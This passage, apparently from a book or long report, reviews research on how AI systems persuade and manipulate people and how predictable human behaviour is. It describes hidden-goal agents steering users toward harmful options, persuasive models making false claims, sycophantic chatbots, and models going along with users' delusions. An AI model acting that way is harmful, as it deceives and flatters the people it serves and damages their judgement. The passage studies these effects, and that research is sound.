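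The comparison is more useful for judging the machine search, which only matched clever people in this task. Its main advantage was that it needed only records of how people had behaved and a clear definition of success, not insight into psychology. Someone could therefore apply it to many tasks, including ones for which no psychologist has a useful idea. Dezfouli and colleagues applied it to three. They reused existing records for the two-button task but had to collect new data for the other two, from 232 people for the trust game and 770 for the key-pressing task. Models that predict behaviour across many tasks might reduce the need for new data.

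The attacks transferred to people much better here than with most of the pictures. The adversary kept three-quarters of its advantage when it faced people instead of the stand-in, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest changes moved a network 35 percentage points from chance and people only 2. This is probably because the choice model learned from people doing the same task on which the researchers later tested it, while the image networks learned from labelled photographs and had no information about how people see altered ones. The tasks are too different for the comparison to confirm this explanation, but the improvement from robust networks also supports it.

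### When the search leaves familiar territory

A model of people is most reliable in situations like those in its training data. An adversary can gain by leaving them, because an unusual sequence of rewards may produce an unusually large response, but the model's prediction there may be little more than a guess. Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping their models small, with no more than ten units. They also suggest testing the adversary's strategy on people, adding their responses to the training data, refitting the model and searching again. They expect that repeating this would often lead to the desired behaviour, but they did not try it.

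This problem makes undiscovered weaknesses particularly hard to find with a stand-in for people. If people have a strange response that never occurs in ordinary conditions, records of ordinary behaviour will not contain it. A model fitted to those records can predict the response only by luck or because it follows from something more general that the model has learned. The robust image networks had some success in predicting human errors on altered pictures, although nobody had trained them on such errors.

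Searching on living subjects avoids the problem, because measured responses replace a model's predictions. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes experiments in which a computer showed macaques a batch of generated images and recorded how strongly a chosen cell or small group of cells fired. The computer used those responses to produce the next batch, and repeated the process.

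Dezfouli and colleagues considered training their adversary directly on people but rejected the idea because it would take too long and need too many trials. That might be less of an obstacle for a company with millions of users, which could vary a message, count the clicks and keep whatever worked, without a theory or a model of people. This kind of search suits clicks and purchases, which the company can count within seconds, much better than false beliefs or memories. To measure those, someone has to ask each person what she believes or remembers, and may have to wait weeks to find out whether the belief or memory has lasted.

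## What conversational AI achieves by persuasion

A chatbot can also try to change people's minds by arguing with them. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and researchers have run large experiments on how much these conversations change what people think and do. Chatbots may succeed mainly by giving reasons, as a very fast and well-read campaigner would, or through errors that people cannot correct, like those in the checker shadow illusion.

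### How far a conversation moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK each chat with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for the statement, and then rated their agreement again. The baseline was the average rating in a control group that had no such conversation.

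On average, people moved 9.4 points further than the control group towards the side the models argued for, enough to take someone from 46, just on the side of disagreement, to about 55. GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 10 points in conversation, but by only about 7 with a 200-word written message.

### What made some models more persuasive

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The pattern was unreliable among models that companies had refined with their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger, moved them 10.5 and 9.1.

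Refining the models mattered more than their size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, which applies the method of searching with a stand-in model to conversation. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of freely available models, but only about 0.6 points to that of the companies' own models. It made a small model that could run on a laptop as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

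Personal tailoring added 0.4 points to persuasion on average and never more than 1, a smaller effect than many people fear. The researchers told some models what the participant thought and why, and trained others on records that also included details such as age, gender and party. A company that holds years of someone's private messages might do better, but the experiment provides no evidence that persuasion depends on finding each person's weakness.

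Each model also received one of eight instructions on how to argue. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than this basic instruction: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

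Across the eight instructions, each extra factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions tested. These are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims.

### More claims, less accuracy

A model with web access, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81 per cent of the claims accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30 per cent of them wrong, or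 six or seven false claims, compared with about one for the average version.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A model told to produce a great many facts may run short of true ones.

False claims probably matter more to persuasion when the conclusion is false. In 2026 Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in the theories about as effectively as it lowered belief. It became much less effective at promoting them when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

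### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had good reason to try hard. Both held text conversations with strangers about ten UK policy questions, and the researchers did not tell the strangers whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

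The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

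| Persuader | Shift in agreement beyond the control group |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

No individual human persuader reliably beat the AI's average. Among listeners who began on the opposite side, 48 per cent changed sides after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

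The AI's advantage came from how fast it could write. It answered within a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The contest therefore partly tested typing speed. Debaters are used to speaking, and the rules stopped them from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. The result may not hold face to face.

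The effect was already nearly 12 points for GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments. It doesn't seem to have grown much even though models became much more capable over the following year, but the two sets of experiments used different issues and conversations of different lengths.

### Reasons, or the look of reasons

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may strengthen the case slightly. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without evaluating the arguments themselves. The first two would be persuasion, at least when the claims are true, while the third would be closer to manipulation.

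Listeners were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

None of this requires a cognitive illusion. Few people know the relevant figures on ten policy questions, and nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. A listener who changes her mind because of a false statistic is reasoning sensibly from it, like the shopper misled by the countdown, and a search engine or a few hours of checking would expose much of the deception. Chatbots may also benefit from known illusions, such as the tendency to believe repeated statements, but these experiments did not isolate any.

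### From opinion to action

People can state an opinion without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to take an action after a conversation of about seven minutes. The main test was whether they would sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, with their name and email address.

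The persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. People also gave more of a small bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In a dull task where they could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation, they clicked only two more times than people in the neutral chat, and that result depended on a single petition.

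Approaches that changed opinions more did not tend to get more people to act. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Instructions to give facts about the issue changed opinions most and increased signing least, though they still raised it by 16 points. A mixture of techniques, including planning when to act and securing small commitments, raised it by 24 points. The low correlation does not rule out a link, because every approach increased signing by a fairly similar amount, which makes a link hard to detect.

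The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but produced signatures mainly among people who did, which helps to explain the mismatch. To gain these signatures, the AI was prompting people to do what they already favoured, much as the hidden brand name worked only on people who were already thirsty. The AI's effect was far larger, but it is not evidence that an AI can make people act against their wishes.

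The results for donations were similar. In the last experiment of the debating study, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. It is fair to call the AI three times as effective, but the difference was less than 15 pence per person.

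### What is left after some months

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the debating study, the researchers asked 2,782 of its participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

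The researchers argue that inattention or a wish to please the experimenter can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it applies much less to the other 11, some of which may have been politeness to a partner that had just argued a case for 15 minutes.

Some beliefs stay changed for longer. In 2024 Costello and colleagues reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that the reduction had not faded two months later. The AI was arguing for the truth, so later reading was less likely to reverse the change. Opinions about taxes or immigration are more likely to shift back, because people regularly hear new arguments from both sides.

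The evidence is strong for opinions that people state straight after a conversation, and fairly good for persuading them to give a signature or a few pence. It is thin for actions with higher stakes. For ethical reasons, none of these experiments asked anyone to change a vote, spend serious money or take a personal risk. The evidence is thinnest for lasting changes in behaviour. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen an effect, but these studies did not test that.

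### Agents with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied an AI that pretended to be a neutral adviser, whereas the AI in the experiments above argued openly for its side. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones, like a cheap tracker with an expensive subscription. People rated the options, discussed them with an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

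One agent tried to help. A second secretly tried to steer people towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same secret goal and a list of psychological tactics, including guilt, charm and false urgency. In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option 28 per cent of the time with the helpful agent, 61 per cent with the hidden-goal agent and 60 per cent with the agent that also had tactics. The paper's abstract gives 36 per cent for the helpful agent. In the emotional problems, the figures were 13, 42 and 42 per cent.

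A language model apparently doesn't need instructions on how to manipulate people, probably because it has already learned from human writing how people sell, flatter and mislead. If so, forbidding particular tactics would do little to protect users from an agent whose goal conflicts with their interests. Who sets the goal and whether users know about it would matter more.

But the hidden-goal agent's instructions also promised it points for success and told it to reason about the user's emotions and the vulnerabilities associated with their personality. It had the results of the user's personality test as well. Sabour and colleagues therefore compared two agents that were both fairly well equipped to manipulate people. Only 38 people discussed the financial problems with each agent, so the list of tactics could have helped or hurt by more than ten percentage points without the study detecting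 it.

The tactics may also have revealed that the agent had a motive of its own. Without being asked, 29 per cent of participants who discussed financial problems with the third agent mentioned signs of such a motive, compared with 13 per cent for the second. Participants also lost nothing by taking bad advice, because they were choosing an imaginary product for an imaginary buyer. With their own money at stake, they might have looked for a second opinion.

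### Misleading explanations for wrong answers

An AI can also mislead people by defending a mistake. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people an AI's answers to questions in subjects such as medicine, business, law and mathematics. Some answers were wrong and came with an explanation designed to make them convincing. The researchers varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of these explanations.

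People trusted the wrong answers almost as much as right answers with honest explanations. The most effective explanations imitated an expert, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and the field's usual kind of reasoning. People trusted explanations much less when the style did not suit the subject. They were more vulnerable on harder questions. They were also more vulnerable in subjects that depend on facts, such as medicine, than in mathematics, where a reader can follow the steps.

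This fits the debating results. People who can't check a claim themselves judge it by its presentation, which normally makes sense because real experts do cite evidence and write calmly. But a language model can present a wrong answer this way as easily as a right one. The experiment mainly measured trust, though, and someone who trusts an answer about an invented patient may still be more careful with her own prescription. Trust also fell gradually when participants repeatedly caught the AI making mistakes.

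### Measuring harmful manipulation

AI companies have begun to test their models for this kind of influence before releasing them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. One group talked to a model that had a secret goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt. A second group's model also had a secret goal but was instructed not to deceive. The baseline group read cards with one-sided arguments, so it was also exposed to some influence.

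In the policy conversations, the first model used manipulative techniques in 30 per cent of its replies and the second in 9 per cent. Both changed opinions on policy more than the cards did, but the first was not significantly better than the second. Explicit manipulation was more effective on some measures of belief about investments and health. On health, the second model, which was not told to manipulate, was worse than the cards at strengthening a view that people already held. Counting manipulative techniques is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a model will sway people, as the similar results of Sabour's two agents also suggest.

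The researchers measured two actions for each of the three topics, such as signing a petition or staking a small bonus on an investment. The conversations had more effect than the cards on only two of these six actions. Results in India also differed on most measures from those in Britain and the United States, so tests in those two countries may not predict the effect elsewhere.

These tests help determine whether a model has reached a formal threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google's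 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes an earlier alert threshold. When a model reaches it, the company assesses the model more closely and may then restrict access, add monitoring or protect the model against theft.

Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. But that level is defined with the word "substantially" and no number, and Google DeepMind (2026) still describes it as exploratory. The framework also treats manipulation as a way people might misuse a model, so this threshold is not aimed at a model that manipulates people for its own ends. OpenAI, by contrast, included persuasion among the risks it tracked in 2023, then removed it in 2025 and now relies on rules about how people may use its models.

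### Flattery

A chatbot can influence people without anyone intending it to. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had begun to praise almost anything users said. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had varied its product, measured approval and kept what worked, and in doing so had exploited people's long-standing weakness for agreement and praise.

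Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. Complaints from users are therefore unlikely to push companies to fix the problem.

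The effect on judgement is clear, but it was again measured soon after a short exchange. Flattery also pushes people in a direction they have already chosen. To make someone believe something new, an AI would have to combine flattery with other methods.

### Delusions after long chatbot use

The most dramatic changes that people attribute to chatbots are delusions. Users have come to believe that a chatbot was conscious, that it had chosen them for a mission, or that they had made a great scientific discovery together, and some have been hospitalized.

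Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the idea and told her, "You're not crazy." She had also been short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered with medication in hospital, but three months later she stopped her antipsychotic, went back to the stimulants and long chats, and relapsed.

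Søren Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who had warned of the danger in 2023, and his colleagues later searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by feeding delusions. Many cases have probably gone unrecorded, because doctors rarely ask about chatbots. But all 38 were already patients, and the records cannot show how they would have fared without a chatbot.

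Company figures also don't establish whether chatbots cause psychosis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people a week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. But about 0.4 per cent of adults have a psychotic disorder in any given year, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT, so OpenAI's figure could arise even if chatbots had no effect on users' mental health. The figure doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either, because it covers only people whose messages contained signs of illness.

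Controlled studies have not established whether chatbots contribute to delusions in their users. Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) fed scripted conversations with a delusional user to eight models and found that all of them went along with the delusion to some extent, but they did not test the effect on people. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The study had no group without a chatbot, and it did not measure delusions.

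Cause and effect are even harder to separate with psychosis. Someone becoming manic often sleeps little and talks a great deal, and a chatbot is available all night, so long conversations could be an early symptom, a cause, or both. People have also built delusions around radio and television, so the appearance of a chatbot in a delusion does little to show that the chatbot caused it. Unlike a radio, though, a chatbot replies, and most psychiatrists would worry about a friend who agreed with a patient's every strange idea at any hour. Chatbots plausibly make some vulnerable people worse and bring on an episode in a few who might otherwise have stayed well.

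Researchers cannot ethically try to induce psychosis, but they could compare how often heavy users have a first episode of it before and after a company makes its chatbot less agreeable. They would need the company's usage records and the users' medical histories, obtained with the users' consent. They would also need a very large sample, because first episodes are rare.

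## How well human behaviour can be predicted

Nobody can yet predict which chatbot users will develop delusions. A deceiver would face the same difficulty with any weakness that affects only some people, because it is hard to exploit an effect without knowing its direction, its size and whom it affects. Predicting how people will respond therefore matters as much as discovering their weaknesses, and psychologists have a mixed record at making such predictions.

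### Findings that hold up when researchers repeat them

Many published effects are weaker than first reported, and some may not exist. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where possible. Of the 97 studies that had originally found an effect, only 35 clearly found it again. About 89 should have done so if all the original effects had been real and accurately measured. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell by half, from 0.40 to 0.20.

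One failed replication does not prove that an effect is false, since the new participants or setting may have differed in ways that mattered. But failures were more common in social psychology, where a quarter of the effects replicated, than in cognitive psychology, where half did. Effects were also more likely to replicate if the original evidence was strong, and less likely if the finding was surprising. A newly discovered psychological weakness would probably be surprising, so there is reason to doubt that it would replicate.

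The Open Science Collaboration also compared how often simple effects and interactions were replicated. In an interaction, one thing's effect depends on another, as when a message works on anxious people but not on calm ones. Simple effects were replicated 47 per cent of the time and interactions 22 per cent. Anyone who wants to match a trick to a person needs to know about interactions, which are among psychology's least reliable results.

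*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) tested fewer effects much more thoroughly, repeating 28 studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Most effects were tested in about 60 groups of participants. Fifteen of the 28 effects appeared again in the original direction. The median standardised effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the repeats. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen person exposed to the influence would outscore a randomly chosen person who wasn't about 54 per cent of the time, instead of 66 per cent.

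| Claimed effect | Original size | Size when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| People see harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| People overestimate how many others would choose as they do | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| People value a smaller offer more when they see it on its own | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The framing of a choice changes the decision | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| People think that tempting fate makes bad luck likelier | 0.39 | 0.18 |
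| An irrelevant number nearby shifts an estimate | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Cues about heat increase belief in global warming | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Thinking about a wrong act makes people want to clean | 1.02 | 0.00 |

The largest effects in the table come from questions that people considered directly. Most of the effects that vanished relied on a slight cue to influence a separate judgement or action, such as words about old age that were meant to make students walk slowly. Influences that people barely notice would be the most useful to a deceiver, but they also fail to appear most often.

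### Variation between groups and between people

Effects varied surprisingly little from place to place. Klein and colleagues found that the effect being tested accounted for about 78 per cent of the variation in effect sizes, while the group being tested accounted for less than 1 per cent. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), an earlier project with 13 effects and 36 groups, led to a similar conclusion.

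This is partly because an effect that doesn't exist can't vary much. The large effects varied more, but usually only modestly. Of the 14 most reliable effects, 13 were about the same size in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies as elsewhere. The exception was a tendency to associate wealth with the north of a city, which probably depends on where rich people live locally.

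This is useful to an exploiter, since a trick that reliably works on students in Poland will probably work on students in Chile. But in choosing the 28 effects, Klein and colleagues favoured short tasks that people could do in a web browser. How people respond to a long conversation about religion or family might depend much more on culture.

Even if an effect has the same average size everywhere, it may come from large changes in a few people, as in the charity appeal example, so a deceiver still could not count on it working on any particular target.

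### Why a list of biases is not a theory

Popular lists of cognitive biases contain nearly two hundred names, but a list of names is not enough to predict which bias will operate in a given situation, whom it will affect, or how strongly.

Some cognitive biases lead to opposite predictions. After a coin lands heads five times in a row, people may expect tails because it seems "due" (the gambler's fallacy). But after a basketball player scores five times in a row, they may expect him to score again (the hot-hand belief). If a share price has risen for five days, either bias could apply, so we can use one or the other to explain whatever an investor did, but not to predict what he will do.

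Effects that share a name can also differ greatly in strength. Anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull an estimate towards it, is among the most reliable effects in psychology when people first have to say whether the answer is above or below the number. When the number was merely nearby, as in the table above, the effect almost disappeared. Someone who knew only that people are prone to anchoring could not have predicted the difference.

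A theory connects an error to the conditions that produce it. For a small range of pictures, Weiss and colleagues' model of motion perception predicts the direction and size of an error from the contrast and shape of a moving object. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choices, does something similar for gambles, but it doesn't cover how people learn, plan or explore. No such theory covers all of these areas.

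Psychologists may also have paid too little attention to prediction. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) cites Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall's argument that the field has concentrated on explaining behaviour, and that its theories have little or unknown ability to predict it. Lin and colleagues trained a tiny neural network on 8,257 records of a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. The network matched the overall rate of cooperation almost perfectly, but still made mistakes about individual players. Averages are easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

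### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt so far to predict behaviour across many tasks is Centaur, a model presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Its developers collected more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They described each experiment in ordinary language, including what every participant saw and chose, then further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of that number. The training took about five days on one processor.

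The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it with the same logarithmic penalty that Dezfouli and colleagues used for their network, averaged over the choices. A score of 0.44 means that a model typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice the participant made. The table converts the published scores in this way.

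| Test | Centaur | Llama without extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice between three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. This is impressive because psychologists had designed each of those models for a particular kind of task. Centaur also predicted behaviour well when magic carpets replaced spaceships in the story around a task, and when a task had three options. But its training data already included similar tasks with two options and with more than three, so the three-option test was not very different from what it was trained on.

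Logical reasoning was a harder test, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left it out of the training data. Centaur scored about 20 per cent on questions from an American law school entrance test. That test normally offers five answers, and if the experiment did too, giving each answer an equal chance would have scored about the same. The scoring heavily penalises confident mistakes, so Centaur may still have learned something useful about people's answers, but it was far from predicting them well. Logical reasoning is also the area in which Johnson-Laird and Savary found illusions like the missing ace.

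Centaur also saw each person's earlier choices before it predicted the next one. Someone who has chosen the left button eight times in a row will often choose it again, and a model can learn that pattern without capturing the reason for it. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur on some tasks using its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. In one task it scored an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do.

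### Prediction without explanation

Critics object more to the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind than to its predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can produce the same answers in completely different ways, so matching human answers does not show that a system thinks like a human.

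An exploiter might not care why a model predicts people correctly, as long as it does. The reasons matter when the exploiter tries something new, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons may make mistakes when the situation changes. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. A search for human weaknesses that relied on Centaur would therefore miss the limits of human memory, at least in that task.

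The training data are also narrow. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that they came mainly from educated people in industrialised Western countries. Binz told Whalen that other researchers still needed to validate the model, and his team has made it freely available so that they can.

Researchers have since used more kinds of data and tried other methods. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models that draw on behavioural science papers (Be.FM), large social surveys (Socrates) and social media (HumanLLM). It also describes GeCCo, which uses a language model to write short programs that represent theories of how people do a task. These programs predicted behaviour at least as well as Centaur, and a psychologist can read them. If that result holds for more tasks, there may be less of a trade-off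 between prediction and explanation than the argument over Centaur suggests. Hidden weaknesses in how people make decisions would also be easier to find, because a readable rule can show where their choices will go wrong.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Someone choosing between messages may only need to predict which will work best on average, not how each person will respond. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85. It was at least as high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so GPT-4 was not just reproducing results from its training data.

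A high correlation shows that a forecaster ranks effects well, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is twice the true value. GPT-4 similarly tended to overestimate effects. It may have learned this from published research, where, as the replication projects showed, reported effects tend to be too large.

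GPT-4 was also much less accurate on very large studies that compared many ways of changing attitudes or behaviour. These studies are closer to what an exploiter would want to predict, especially when they measure what people do rather than how they answer a survey. Newer models may well forecast better, but discovering a type of message that nobody has tried would take more than forecasting which known type will work best.

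### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of a person would make mistakes, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could achieve given this inconsistency.

Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee 80 per cent of the time, and nothing in the model's data explains the exceptions. The model does best by always predicting tea, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Her own choices on two separate days will match only 68 per cent of the time, which is the sum of a 64 per cent chance of tea on both days (0.8 × 0.8) and a 4 per cent chance of coffee on both days (0.2 × 0.2). Her consistency therefore helps to estimate the highest accuracy the model can reach, but the two figures are not the same.

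Joon Sung Park and colleagues measured this kind of consistency in 2024. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The model matched people's real answers about 69 per cent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues reported the ratio of these two figures, 85 per cent, as the model's accuracy relative to people's own consistency.

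That figure probably slightly overstates how well the model predicts people. For questions with two possible answers, the tea example implies that 81 per cent consistency limits accuracy to a maximum of between 81 and 90 per cent. Survey questions often have more than two answers, so this is only a rough guide. The model also had two hours of honest answers about people's lives, and predicting what someone will say in a survey is easier than predicting what they will do under pressure.

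A noise ceiling can rise when a model is given more information, because some of the variation that looks random has causes missing from the data. If the woman has coffee whenever she has slept badly, a model with data on her sleep could do better than 80 per cent. A company that can read someone's messages and track her movements has more information than a psychologist. Nobody knows how much of the variation would remain if a model had all the relevant information.

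The ceiling also matters less for groups. If 1,000 people each independently choose tea over coffee with a probability of 80 per cent, the number who choose tea will usually be between 775 and 825, even though nobody can predict which individuals will choose coffee.

### Chaos as a limit on prediction

Better information may not always help, because in a chaotic system small differences at the start grow exponentially, so a tiny measurement error eventually ruins the forecast. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argue that chaos could limit how well even an arbitrarily intelligent machine could predict a human brain. Their standard example is the weather, where forecasts are fairly good for a few days but after about ten days are worse than a guess based on the usual climate.

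The mathematics is simple. If an error doubles every minute, then:

error after t minutes = starting error × 2ᵗ

After ten minutes the error is 1,024 times its original size. A predictor who measures the starting state a thousand times more precisely can therefore forecast only about ten minutes further ahead, and another thousandfold improvement adds ten more. Since no measurement is perfect, greater intelligence cannot extend the forecast indefinitely.

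Heninger and Johnson say that individual neurons and small networks of them can behave either regularly or chaotically. In chaotic behaviour, tiny differences grow into large ones. It is not known whether the brain as a whole amplifies such differences enough to change what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over someone.

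Much behaviour is not chaotic in this way. Most people who went to work this morning will go again tomorrow, and the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal every time. A system can behave regularly even if its parts are chaotic. Even when the details of a chaotic system are unpredictable, its averages may still be predictable. For example, a forecaster who cannot predict the weather next 14 July can still say that it will probably be warmer than in January.

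### Steering without a long forecast

Influencing someone may not require predicting their behaviour far ahead. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she can watch it and hit it when it comes near. Similarly, a chatbot can read each reply before it writes the next message. If its uncertainty about a person doubles with every exchange, that uncertainty would grow about a thousandfold over a script of ten messages written in advance. A chatbot that adjusts to each reply has to deal with only one doubling at a time.

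In the two-button task, the adversary trained on 484 people's choices predicted one choice at a time and adjusted after each result. Adjusting in this way is a good reply to the argument from chaos, at least for influence during a conversation. Chaos is a stronger objection to the claim that a message could set off a particular action weeks later, with no further contact.

But feedback alone does not give a chatbot control over a person. The pinball player can see the ball and has flippers that can reverse its direction. A chatbot receives only what a person types, and she may hide her doubts or say she agrees to end the conversation. Even with complete information about her thoughts, it may be unable to produce a reply that would change her mind. And unlike a ball, she can notice that the chatbot is steering her, ask a friend, or leave.

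### What can be inferred from ignorance

People may well have psychological weaknesses that nobody has described. Psychologists have mostly tested effects that someone happened to think of, often in short tasks with volunteers, and they have no general theory for predicting the rest. A serious weakness could depend on an unusual sequence of events that no experiment has included, so its absence from the literature is only modest evidence that it doesn't exist.

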